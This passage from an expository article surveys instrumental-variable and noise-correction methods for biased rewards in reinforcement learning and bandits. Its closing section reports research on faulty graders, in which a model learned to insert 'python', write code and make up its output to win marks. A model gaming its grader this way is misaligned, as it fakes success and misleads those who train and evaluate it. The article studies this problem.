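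Weights also become very large over many steps, because they multiply. If each action in a ten-step sequence had a probability of 0.5, only about one patient in 1,024 followed that sequence, and that patient's record gets a weight of 1,024.

Sometimes the actions are not fully random, but something random influences them and can serve as an instrument. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline ticket prices. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so a learner that does not know about holidays may conclude that higher prices attract customers. Higher fuel costs also raise prices, but they do not directly affect how many people want to fly. The changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs therefore reveal the effect of price.

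In the hospital, the instrument could be a letter recommending the treatment, sent to half the patients at random. Suppose it raises the share who get treated from 80% to 90% of severe cases and from 20% to 40% of mild ones. Overall, the treated share rises from 50% to 65%, and the recovery rate rises from 0.600 to 0.615. Dividing the change in recovery by the change in treatment gives

0.015 / 0.15 = 0.10

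which is the true effect. The letter has to change how many patients get treated, and it must affect recovery only through the treatment. If it also persuaded people to stop smoking, the estimate would credit the treatment with the benefit. When the treatment's effect varies between patients, the ratio describes only the patients whose treatment the letter changed, provided it did not put anyone off.

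Instruments need a lot of data, because the random influence usually changes only a few decisions. For the effect to be two standard errors above zero, the hospital would need about 8,500 patients in each group, whereas a trial would need 190 in each arm.

If treatment is harmful and the hospital over-records recovery, each of these methods still gives an effect of +0.10. The letter, for example, is no longer a valid instrument, because it leads to more treatment and so to more falsely recorded recoveries. A variable that shifts the action will normally also shift any error that the action causes.

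### Random price shocks

A study of retail pricing shows how much depends on the estimator. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, consider a seller who sets a price p each period after observing features x, such as the season or the colour of a dress. True demand is

D = bp + f(x) + noise

where b is negative and f is some curve. The seller assumes a straight line, a + cx, in place of f(x). The part of f that the line misses ends up in the error. Since the seller also sets prices by looking at x, prices can be correlated with this error, and the regression then blames or credits the price for demand that the features produced. Nothing is missing from the database here. The confounder is a curve missing from the model.

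Including the features in the regression would solve the problem if prices were always the same linear function of the features, plus random variation. But the function changes as the seller's estimates change, and limits on the price make it nonlinear.

Nambiar and colleagues propose adding a random shock to every price. The seller calculates the price that looks best under the current estimates and then raises or lowers it by a small amount Δp, with equal probability. The price effect comes from the shocks alone:

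b̂ = Σ Δp·D / Σ Δp²

The shock is unrelated to the features, the seller's chosen price and the noise, so the average of Δp·D is b times the average of Δp². The seller then subtracts b̂p from demand and fits a and c to what remains. The shocks shrink in proportion to t^(−1/4), so after 10,000 periods they are a tenth of their original size.

In one simulation, the true price effect was −0.90, and the seller knew it lay between −1.2 and −0.5. The table shows the estimates after 5,000 periods, averaged over 200 runs.

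| Method | Random shocks in the price? | Estimated price effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge the price that looks best | No | −0.50 |
| Ordinary regression on the full price | Yes | −0.50 |
| Regression on the shocks alone | Yes | −0.91 |

Adding shocks generated by the same rule did not improve the ordinary regression. Its estimate went to the edge of the allowed range and would presumably have gone further. With its other estimates, the seller would charge 1.50 for a product with average features, while the best straight-line model recommends about 1.14. This is the pooling problem again, because most of the price variation still came from the seller's own decisions.

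Using only the shocks makes the estimate less precise. In their online supplement, Nambiar and colleagues vary how far the true curve departs from a straight line. When it is nearly straight, ordinary regression estimates the price effect at −0.86, close to the truth, and pricing with it earns more than pricing with the shock method because it uses all the variation in price. A seller who isn't sure whether confounding is present has to weigh a small, certain loss of precision against a potentially large bias.

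Even the shock method does not find the true curve. Its loss relative to the best straight-line model grows with the square root of time, and Nambiar and colleagues prove that no pricing rule can improve on that rate. In the basic model, its loss relative to a seller who knew f still grows in proportion to time.

Nambiar and colleagues also tested the method on three years of sales data from a chain of department stores, supplied by Oracle Retail. An ordinary regression on the historical data estimated price effects close to zero, and for one of the four product groups it estimated that higher prices increased sales. They then built a more believable model of demand, using the average price in other districts that week as an instrument, and simulated 35 weeks of sales under each pricing method. The shock method earned 3–20% more than ordinary regression with shocks, and came within 4% of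 the best possible revenue.

These figures depend on a demand model whose accuracy is limited by the quality of its instrument, and no customer ever saw the prices. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its size. Sales revenue is also easy to record correctly, which helped because the shocks had to correct only for confounding.

### What a coin toss throws away

Randomising gives correct averages, but sometimes the hidden factor that caused the confounding would have been useful. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl illustrate this with a dishonest casino that has two slot machines, each legally required to pay out at least 30% of the time. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. Drunkenness and blinking lights together determine which machine a gambler is drawn to, although the gamblers do not know this. The machines detect both and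 pay less to gamblers who follow their inclination.

| | Drawn to machine 1 | Drawn to machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payout rate on machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Payout rate on machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

Inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random and find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, so the casino passes inspection. Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time. Both figures are correct, but neither gives a reason to prefer one machine. In the simulations, standard bandit methods, including epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, did no better than choosing a machine at random because, like the inspectors, they learn each machine's average payout when everyone is made to play it.

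A gambler who always switches away from the machine they were about to choose wins 45% of the time. To discover this, the learner must record each gambler's intended choice and randomise separately within each group of gamblers who intended to play the same machine. The intended choice serves as a measure of the hidden factors, even though the learner never observes who was drunk.

Over 1,000 plays, standard Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer times than the best policy, the same shortfall as choosing by coin toss. A version that used the gambler's inclination as context won 11 fewer times than the best policy. A third version also started from records of how gamblers had done when they followed their inclination, and its shortfall was about 1. Such records are usually useless for comparing machines, but they correctly show the payout for following one's inclination, so this version had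 to learn only the payouts for going against it.

In a second simulation, gamblers who chose freely won 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while random assignment gave 35% and 37.5%. Here the trial does show that machine 2 is better on average. But gamblers who play the machine they are not inclined to choose win 45% of the time, so always playing machine 2 would still give up a sixth of the attainable wins.

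The casino is an extreme case, since its owners designed the payouts to punish inclinations. The hospital gives a better idea of what to expect. If treatment adds 0.10 for everybody, the doctor's inclination doesn't help in choosing treatments. Suppose instead that treatment adds 0.30 for severe cases and subtracts 0.10 for mild ones, so that the average gain in a trial is still 0.10 and the result favours treating everyone. Among patients the doctor would have treated, four-fifths are severe and the average gain is 0.22. Among the others, the average effect is −0.02. Treating only the patients the doctor would have chosen yields 0.11 per patient overall, slightly more than the 0.10 from treating everyone, with half as many treatments.

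In their later introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues call the technique counterfactual randomisation and develop it into a general theory of policies that take the agent's intended action as an input. The technique requires someone whose intended action carries information missing from the database, and a way to record that intention before a random assignment replaces it. For example, a hospital could ask its doctors to enter the treatment they would choose before the computer assigns one. A program that chooses using only the recorded state and its own random numbers has no intention that would add such information.

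## How do instrumental variables correct the learning rule?

In the hospital example, a randomly sent letter served as an instrument for a treatment that doctors and patients still chose. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent learns only from the part of its behaviour that instruments predict.

Instrumental variables are much older than reinforcement learning. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) traces them to a 1928 book by the economist Philip Wright on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils.

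### Two regressions instead of one

Suppose the riders' bonus on a delivery platform has two parts. Each month head office raises or lowers it by 1 at random (z), and the local manager raises or lowers it by another 1 (w). The bonus, relative to its usual level, is a = z + w, and the true reward equals a. Managers who raise the bonus also press customers for good ratings, which adds an error of e = 0.5w. Four cases are equally common:

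| Head office, z | Manager, w | Bonus, a | Error, e | Measured reward, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

An ordinary regression of R on a gives a slope of 1.25, but the true slope is 1. Two-stage least squares recovers the true slope with two regressions. The first predicts the bonus from head office's part, z. The bonus averages 1 when z is 1 and −1 when z is −1, so the prediction is z. The second regresses the measured reward on this prediction. R also averages 1 and −1 in the two groups, so the slope is 1. The managers' errors cancel because they are as often positive as negative in both groups.

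The corrected slope predicts the measured rewards worse. Its average squared error is 0.25, against 0.125 for the wrong slope, because the managers' pressure on customers accounts for part of the wrong slope's fit. A company that chose between the two models by predictive accuracy would therefore keep the biased one. Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, prove more generally that when explanatory variables are correlated with the error, the total squared prediction error of the true coefficients exceeds that of the best-fitting ones by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the number of observations.

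Wu and colleagues also describe a variant called the control function method, which keeps the actual bonus in the second regression and adds the leftover from the first, here w, as another explanatory variable. In this example it gives the same slope. It can be more precise, but it is less robust because it relies on the leftover capturing the error in the right form.

### The corrected updates

In Q-learning with a linear value function, the agent multiplies each correction by the features φ(s,a). The weights settle where these products average to zero, and a biased reward adds the unwanted term E[e φ(s,a)] to that average.

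Let Z be a list of instruments. Li and colleagues first predict the features from the instruments, as φ(s,a) ≈ ΓZ, where the matrix Γ is the one an ordinary regression would find:

E[ ( φ(s,a) − ΓZ ) Zᵀ ] = 0

They then multiply the correction by the predicted features instead of the actual ones. The weights now settle where

E[ ( R + γ max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ) ΓZ ] = 0

The error adds E[e ΓZ] = Γ E[eZ] to this average. If the instruments are unrelated to the error, this term is zero, and the condition is the same as it would be with correct rewards.

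The agent doesn't know Γ at the start, so it learns Γ and θ together. After each step it makes two updates, with separate learning rates α₁ and α₂:

Γ ← Γ + α₁ ( φ(s,a) − ΓZ ) Zᵀ

θ ← θ + α₂ [ R + γ max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ] ΓZ

This is IV-Q-learning. The bracket is the same as before and still contains the actual features. Only the multiplier outside it has changed.

In the bonus example with γ = 0 and the correct starting weight, θ = 1, the bracket equals the error e. Ordinary Q-learning multiplies e by a, and the product averages 0.5, so the agent raises a weight that was already correct. IV-Q-learning multiplies e by z, and the product averages zero, so the weight stays at 1. Ordinary Q-learning is the special case of IV-Q-learning in which the features serve as their own instruments, which is valid only if the reward bias is zero.

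### What makes an instrument valid

The instruments must predict the features, and there must be at least as many instruments as features. Otherwise, more than one set of weights would satisfy the settling condition. A feature that is unrelated to the error can serve as its own instrument in Z. For example, if the features are 1, s, a, sa, s² and a², and the error is related only to the action, the agent needs new instruments for a, sa and a².

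The instruments must also be unrelated to the reward error, meaning that the average error must not change with the instruments. A constant error is harmless in a task that never ends, since the intercept absorbs it. In the bonus example, head office's part would fail this requirement if managers pressed customers harder in months when head office had raised the bonus.

Learning over many steps also requires that the instrument affect the next state only through the current state and action, which ordinary regression doesn't require. Suppose head office raises bonuses in months when it has money to spare, and spends some of the same money on advertising that brings in users the next month. The update includes the value of the next state, so the agent would credit the bonus with users that the advertising attracted, even if every reward were correct.

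Li and colleagues suggest drawing instruments from past states and actions. Last month's number of users predicts this month's, and if the shocks in each month are independent, it affects next month's only through this month's. But older values predict less. In their simulation, under a policy that sets the action to 0.6 times the state, the state one month earlier explains about 27% of the variation in the current state, the state two months earlier 7%, and the state three months earlier 2%. Past values also fail as instruments if the error depends on the current action, because anything that predicts the action then predicts the error.

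Data cannot fully establish that an instrument is valid, because the true error is unobserved. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test whether an instrument directly affects the outcome, and so often create one by experiment, as in the Oregon health insurance experiment. If there are more instruments than features, researchers can check whether different subsets of instruments give the same answer, although all the instruments may share the same fault.

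### Why the discount factor matters

Even with valid instruments, IV-Q-learning may fail to converge. Each update moves the weights towards a target that contains the agent's estimate for the next state. If errors in that estimate are larger than the errors the update removes, they can grow with repeated updates.

Li and colleagues prove convergence under a condition that rules this out. Let θ̃ be the current error in the weights. The condition requires, by some margin,

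γ² E[ max over a′ of ( φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ̃ )² ] < E[ ( θ̃ᵀΓZ )² ]

The left side is the largest squared value error over next actions, discounted. The right side is the squared value error that appears in the predicted features. With a single feature, θ̃ cancels, and the bonus example gives rough numbers. If next month's bonus can be anything from −2 to 2, the left side is 4γ² and the right side is the average of z², which is 1, so convergence is guaranteed only for γ below 0.5. If all the variation in the bonus were usable, the right side would be 2 and the limit on γ would be 0.71.

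A discount factor near 1 is therefore safe only when the instruments are strong and the actions in the data resemble those the agent will compare in the next state. Li and colleagues state the second condition as a requirement that the behaviour policy be close to the optimal one, which is a problem because the agent is still trying to find the optimal policy. This requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still succeed without it. Ordinary Q-learning with linear value functions has a similar restriction, but using instruments makes it stricter because they discard part of the variation.

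The actor-critic version, IV-AC, avoids the problem by improving the policy that collects the data. The critic estimates the values of the current policy with the corrected update, using the next action the agent really takes instead of the best-looking one:

θ_C ← θ_C + α_C [ R + γ φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ_C − φ(s,a)ᵀθ_C ] ΓZ

The actor's rule is the standard one, where ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the policy's weights that makes action a more likely:

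θ_A ← θ_A + α_A φ(s,a)ᵀθ_C ∇ ln π(a|s)

The actor benefits from the instruments only indirectly, because they make the critic's values correct. For this to work, the critic has to learn faster than the actor, and in the simulation its learning rate is ten times as high. The convergence proof for IV-AC assumes that the policy changes gradually, that the instruments stay informative under every policy the actor might try, and that the policy gradient points towards a single solution. It doesn't limit the discount factor.

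For both algorithms, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, if the learning rates fall at a suitable pace. Li and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the learned policy.

### The simulation

The test problem is a version of the delivery platform. The next state is 0.5 + 0.4S + 0.2A plus noise, and the true reward is SA − A². With γ = 0.95, the best policy is A = 0.061 + 0.532S.

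The action is the sum of two parts, A = A₁ + A₂. A₁ is the policy's intended action plus random variation that has half of the total variance. A₂ is the remaining random variation, and the measured reward is too high by 0.8A₂² plus noise. The agent observes A₁ and uses A₁, SA₁ and A₁² as instruments for A, SA and A².

IV-Q-learning starts either from an "easy" behaviour policy, with an average action of 0.6S, or from a "hard" one, with 0.8S. Each run has 10,000 steps. The tables in the paper include no run of uncorrected Q-learning, but the design determines where it would settle. An agent that sees only the total action can't separate its two parts. Given A, the unseen part A₂ is on average half the distance between A and the policy's average action m(s), so the reward bias is

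b(s,a) = 0.2 ( a − m(s) )² + 0.032

Solving the Bellman equation with r + b in place of r gives the uncorrected policy. The table compares this policy with the published results at s = 1, where the correct action is 0.575 for γ = 0.85 and 0.593 for γ = 0.95. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the correct action.

| Discount factor and starting policy | Long-run bias without correction (calculated) | IV-Q-learning: bias, coverage | IV-AC: bias, coverage |
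|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, easy | −0.006 | −0.001, 99.2% | −0.003, 96.8% |
| 0.85, hard | −0.051 | 0.004, 97.0% | 0.001, 97.2% |
| 0.95, easy | −0.002 | 0.015, 93.8% | 0.006, 96.6% |
| 0.95, hard | −0.046 | 0.050, 72.0% | 0.018, 96.0% |

The second row is the best evidence that the correction works, since IV-Q-learning removes almost all of a substantial bias there. The easy cases had hardly any bias to remove. The reward inflation is smallest at the behaviour policy's average action and nearly flat around it, so it does little harm when that action is close to the best one.

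In the last row, IV-Q-learning ends up as far above the correct action as uncorrected Q-learning would settle below it, and more than a quarter of its intervals miss the correct action. The instruments are as valid as before. The error comes from combining a high discount factor with data from a policy that is far from optimal. Convergence was generally slow, and Li and colleagues had to rescale the updates with a matrix estimated in advance. Without this rescaling, IV-Q-learning might have needed about 400,000 steps.

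IV-AC does well throughout, but these results are weaker evidence for the instruments than they look. The policies it chooses among differ in intercept and slope but share the same A₂, so the error adds 0.064 per step to the average reward of every policy. An uncorrected actor-critic agent should therefore reach the same policy in the long run. The experiment shows that the actor-critic version learns reliably with instruments, but it doesn't test whether they correct a biased policy.

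A third method in the comparison estimated the reward by two-stage least squares and then evaluated new policies by weighting old records. In the last case, it had a bias of −0.021 with 89% coverage and took about a hundred times as long to compute. Its weights became extreme when the new policy differed much from the old one.

### Errors that follow the whole action

Unlike the simulation, the delivery model that Li and colleagues use to introduce reinforcement bias has an error of βA². Anything that raises the incentive A therefore also raises the error, so no instrument for A is valid.

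Using an invalid instrument can increase the bias. Suppose the platform sets A = θS + z, where z is random variation, and uses Sz as an instrument for SA after adding back the known cost. The long-run estimate is then θ⋆ + 2βθ, compared with θ⋆ + βθ for ordinary regression without exploration. With θ⋆ = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the feedback leads to 0.25/(1 − 0.6) = 0.625 instead of 0.357. Unlimited ordinary exploration would lead to the same value, for the same reason.

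The method works only if the error is tied to one part of the action and another part, which is recorded, is free of it. This is plausible if local managers distort the ratings and head office's changes don't affect how they do so. It isn't plausible if riders respond to the total bonus regardless of who set it, which is how Li and colleagues describe the problem in their introduction.

The simulated instrument also relies on exploration, because the state is already among the features and the only new information in A₁ is the agent's own random variation. The random price shocks in the retail study worked the same way. Li and colleagues contrast ordinary exploration with "causal exploration", but their simulated agent also explores in the ordinary way. Unlike a standard learner, it records an error-free part of its random variation and estimates the effects from that part alone.

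### Bandits: when the choice spoils the instrument

One-step problems need no condition on the discount factor, but the selection that causes self-fulfilling bias can make an instrument invalid. On the banner website, random advertising to older people was an instrument for visitors' age. Suppose the site shows a certain banner only to visitors above some age. In weeks with advertising, many of these visitors come because of it, while in other weeks more of them come because people happen to be in a cheerful mood. Among visitors who see the banner, advertising is therefore correlated with a less cheerful mood, so it is no longer a valid instrument.

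IV-Bandit, the algorithm Li and colleagues propose for this problem, avoids selecting the data in this way by keeping all visitors in one regression. For each of M actions, it multiplies the p covariates by an indicator that is 1 when the agent chose that action and 0 otherwise, which gives Mp explanatory variables. The agent's choice can make each of them endogenous, so the algorithm needs at least Mp instruments, or 15 for three banners and five visitor traits. If only age is related to the error, the other four traits can serve as their own instruments, but 11 more are needed.

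Few companies have 15 separate sources of random variation, so Li and colleagues suggest building extra instruments out of existing ones, for example by recording whether an instrument exceeds a threshold. This method requires the error to average zero at every value of the original instruments and the unaffected traits, which is a stronger assumption than zero correlation.

The algorithm has three phases:

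- In the first, it chooses actions at random and runs a separate two-stage regression for each. Random choice leaves the instruments valid within each action's data.
- In the second, it takes the action that looks best according to these estimates and doesn't update them. This produces data similar to what the optimal policy would generate, from which it learns how the instruments relate to the covariates under that policy.
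- In the third, it updates its estimates after every decision with the joint regression, on all data since the start of the second phase. It chooses either greedily or with an upper confidence bound.

The early phases keep estimation errors from compounding. A poor estimate leads to wrong choices, which change the relation between instruments and selected covariates, which worsens the next estimate. Li and colleagues prove that if the estimates are good enough at the start of the third phase, they very probably stay good. Each of the first two phases must last a number of decisions proportional to log T, but the proof requires only that the constant of proportionality be large enough, so it gives little guidance on when to stop experimenting.

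The regret of the greedy version grows like log T, and that of the confidence-bound version like log² T. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 decisions, log T rises by half and log² T a little more than doubles, while the regret of an agent with a persistent wrong belief would grow a hundredfold. These rates depend on favourable assumptions, namely that visitors are independent of one another, that few are close to the point where two banners are equally good, and that every banner is the best for some visitors.

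### Two alternatives with shared coefficients

Zhang and colleagues, like Della Vecchia and Basu, consider problems in which each available action has its own covariates but all actions share the same coefficients. For example, a platform that recommends products may want to know how price affects demand. Sharing coefficients means far fewer instruments are needed, since they have to cover only the d covariates and not every combination of covariate and action.

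| | IV-Bandit | Epsilon-BanditIV | OFUL-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Separate for each action | Shared | Shared |
| Agent compares actions by | Actual covariates | Covariates predicted from k instruments | Actual covariates |
| Growth of regret | log T or log² T | k√T, up to logarithms | √(dkT) log T |

The algorithms in the last two columns must handle sets of actions that may contain many near-ties, which IV-Bandit's assumptions make rare, so the slower growth in those columns doesn't mean that they are worse. When there are as many instruments as covariates, both algorithms match the usual rate for linear bandits without endogeneity.

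Zhang and colleagues' epsilon-BanditIV uses the instruments to predict each action's covariates, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Its choice depends only on the instruments, which are unrelated to the error, so it avoids the selection problem on the banner website. But its regret is measured against the best choice based on predicted covariates, and an agent that also used the actual price of each product might earn a higher reward.

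Occasional random choices keep the estimates accurate, but their frequency ε has to fall slightly more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of decisions so far. If ε falls much more slowly than that, the random choices lose too much reward. The proof that the estimates converge requires tε² to grow without limit, so ε can't fall as fast as 1/√t. Zhang and colleagues suggest √(log t / t), which is about 21% after 100 decisions and 3% after 10,000. In 1,000 simulated trials of 1,000 decisions each, around 94.5% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient.

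OFUL-IV adapts OFUL, a standard linear bandit algorithm that chooses actions using the most optimistic coefficients consistent with its data. Della Vecchia and Basu replace OFUL's estimates with two-stage estimates and recalculate the range of plausible coefficients. They assume that the instruments affect the covariates linearly and are independent of the reward error. In simulations of 5,000 decisions, repeated 20 times, OFUL-IV had lower regret than OFUL, and its advantage grew with the correlation between covariates and error.

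Those simulations test only part of the problem, because in each round the same disturbance enters the covariates of all available actions and so hardly affects which action looks best. If the disturbance differed between actions, OFUL-IV's choices could become correlated with the error, since it chooses by actual covariates.

### Fixed records with known rewards

Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply instruments to records that others have already collected. One of their examples uses about 180,000 records of mothers in Pennsylvania who each had two births between 1995 and 2009. The decision is whether to deliver at a hospital with a high-level intensive care unit for newborns. Doctors and mothers respond to risks that the records omit, so the better hospitals may receive the more dangerous cases. The instrument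 is the extra travel time to a high-level unit, which influences where mothers deliver but arguably doesn't otherwise affect the baby's health.

The method assumes that the next state is F(s,a) + e, where F is unknown and the hidden factor e also influences the recorded action. Averaging over all cases with the same value z of the instrument removes e:

E[ F(s,a) | z ] = E[ s′ | z ]

The algorithm looks for a function F that satisfies this equation for every z, then uses F to compute the best policy by solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last step. An instrument with only two values would provide only two equations, so one with many values, like travel time, is more informative.

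Liao and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, so their method corrects the agent's estimates of its actions' consequences but not errors in the reward. This makes it a complement to IV-Q-learning. The method also requires that hidden factors add to the next state in the same way whatever the action and, in the basic model, that they are independent from one step to the next. The 2024 journal version describes the method as the first provably efficient algorithm for learning from fixed records with instruments.

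The guarantee requires many more records when the instruments are weak. The number required grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of instrument strength, so halving the strength multiplies it by 16. Doubling the number of decisions in each episode also multiplies it by 16, while halving the acceptable loss multiplies it by four.

### Weak instruments

A weak instrument changes the action very little. With one explanatory variable, the estimate is the change in reward divided by this small change in action, so any error in the change in reward is magnified.

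The hospital's letter raised the treated share by 15 percentage points and recovery by 1.5. If it had also led some patients to stop smoking, raising recovery by one more point, the estimate would have been 0.025/0.15 = 0.17 instead of 0.10. If the letter had raised the treated share by only 1.5 points, the same flaw would have given an estimate of (0.0015 + 0.01)/0.015 = 0.77, more than seven times the true effect. A strong instrument can therefore be more useful than a weak one even if its flaw is slightly larger.

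A weak instrument can bias the estimate in a finite sample even if it is valid. The first regression fits some chance correlations between the instruments and the features, so the predicted features keep some of the error they were supposed to exclude. Adding more instruments strengthens the prediction but also makes the regression fit more chance correlations. With as many instruments as observations, the first regression fits perfectly, the predicted features equal the actual ones, and two-stage least squares gives the same biased estimate as ordinary regression. Li and colleagues mention this danger for agents that use many past states and actions as instruments.

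An agent that learns online can also weaken its own instruments. If the useful variation comes from its random choices, reducing them to earn more leaves less information for correcting the estimates. This is why the proofs for IV-AC and epsilon-BanditIV restrict how quickly, or how far, the random variation may shrink. A company that stops experimenting once its policy looks good may no longer be able to detect changes in the reward error.

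### Recent extensions

Shao's 2025 thesis extends instruments for fixed records to relations too complicated for linear regression. Neural networks can estimate both stages, but their first-stage errors shrink slowly and would normally carry over into the second. To reduce this effect, Shao uses a second-stage formula in which small first-stage errors have almost no effect, and trains the first stage on data separate from those on which the second stage uses its predictions. The thesis reports better results than earlier methods on instrumental regression and gives guarantees for one-step decisions. It also covers copying an expert whose actions depended on things the records omit. The thesis still assumes that the instruments are valid.

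The current version of Li and colleagues' paper also applies IV-Q-learning to corporate share repurchases. It leaves open how to let the number of features grow with the data and which instruments would be worth the cost for a company to create.

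## What can detect or correct the bias when there is no instrument?

Everitt and colleagues proved in their no-free-lunch theorem that an agent needs outside knowledge to separate the true reward from the bias. An instrument is one source of this knowledge. Other sources can include the measurement's known error rate, better measurements of a few cases, indirect signs of a hidden factor, or a limit on how bad the errors can get.

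### Known error rates

Suppose each action truly succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), and the agent sees a report R that is sometimes wrong. The false-positive rate ρ₊ is the share of failures reported as successes. The false-negative rate ρ₋ is the share of successes reported as failures. The average report is then ρ₊ after a failure and 1 − ρ₋ after a success, so

E[ R | y ] = ρ₊ + J y, where J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

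Solving for y gives a corrected reward whose average is the true one:

R̂ = (R − ρ₊) / J

With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3, J is 0.6. The agent counts a reported success as 1.5 and a reported failure as −0.17. On average, a true success is then worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a true failure is worth 0.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* that tabular Q-learning converges to the true optimal values if it uses R̂ in place of R. But dividing by J magnifies random variation, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J², which is about 3 at J = 0.6 and 100 at J = 0.1.

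The agent often does not need the correction. If all actions have the same error rates, an action with a true success rate of p has a measured rate of ρ₊ + Jp. If the report is better than chance, J is positive and the measured rate rises with p, so the actions stay in the right order. The correction matters when episodes vary in length, because a constant error can then change the decision.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows this. The agent balances a pole and earns 1 for every step, up to 200, but it sees some of those rewards as −1. When it sees more than half of them that way, the average observed reward is negative, so dropping the pole early looks best. At a high noise level, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) scored 17 with the raw rewards and 186 with the corrected ones.

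Unequal error rates can reverse the order of the actions. Here neither action has any false negatives:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0 | 0.30 |
| Measured success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.65 |

Someone who knew B's own error rate could recover its true value, (0.65 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.50. But correcting both actions with one shared pair of error rates leaves B ahead, because it applies the same increasing linear function to both numbers, which preserves their order. Response error usually follows the pattern in this table, since the action changes how often the report is wrong.

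Wang and colleagues also estimate unknown error rates. For each state and action, their agent treats the most common report as the true reward and counts how often other reports differ from it. This works only if the true reward is the same every time and the most common report is correct. If the true reward varies, the agent can't distinguish an action that succeeds 70% of the time from one that always succeeds but is misreported 30% of the time. If an action always fails but most of its failures are reported as successes, the agent treats it as one that always succeeds.

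The method raised average scores on five Atari games by 70% or more, but the researchers had added the errors themselves, at rates that did not depend on the state.

### Imperfect graders for language models

Much recent work on reward errors concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes several answers to a question, and a program marks each one 1 or 0, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on the code. The most common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers marked above the average more likely.

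The graders make many mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies. In one, a rule-based grader of maths answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same problem set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

If the errors are random, the average mark of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong answer by exactly J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rate or Fate?* that the model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They confirmed this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with artificially flipped marks. Their theory also predicts that with any positive J, the model reaches the same accuracy as it would with perfect marks, but more slowly.

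Other experiments cast doubt on that prediction. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two smaller models learned grade-school maths from partly wrong marks, and giving them more attempts per question did not close the gap to training with correct marks. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

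The two sets of experiments also differed in which errors were more harmful, with false positives worse in Python and false negatives worse in grade-school maths. One possible reason is that most of the Python answers were wrong, so a given false-positive rate affected more of them. In grade-school maths, most answers are probably right by the end of training.

El Mansouri and colleagues tried the correction on real graders. They set aside a fifth of a maths dataset, changed half of the correct answers in that fifth to wrong ones, and counted the grader's mistakes. One grader accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. A small Llama model trained on its marks reached 59.2% accuracy with the correction and 52.5% without it. On programming problems, with a grader that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction improved a small Qwen model's result from 9.0% to 10.5%.

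These gains may not have come from removing bias. The experiments used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so subtracting ρ₊ from every mark changes nothing, because the group average falls by the same amount. Only the division by J has an effect. For the maths grader, it makes every update about 1.7 times as large relative to the penalty. Giving the reward more weight might have worked as well. In a test with artificial errors, one corrected model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the same model trained on perfect marks. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, which helps a model generalise.

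Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true marks instead. This changes how much each question counts, but not which of its answers are favored.

Errors that depend on the answer are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers and gave the grader specific faults. Random errors only delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. But some false positives did lasting damage:

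| Grader's fault | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, although training no longer does much to improve it. To get "python" into its answers, the model learned to write code and make up the output. In another run, the grader accepted answers that were nearly right, and its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. This is the same feedback as on the delivery platform, since training moves the model towards the answers that the grader judges least accurately. The grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

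Gupta and Joshi found that no study had tested an error-rate correction against faults that a model can learn to exploit. In an easier case, where the answer key contained wrong answers typical of the model's own mistakes, the correction did not help even when it used the true error rates.

Error rates can also differ between groups of questions. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) recommends measuring these rates separately for each language. A grader that rejects more correct answers in one language discourages the model from using its usual answer format in that language.

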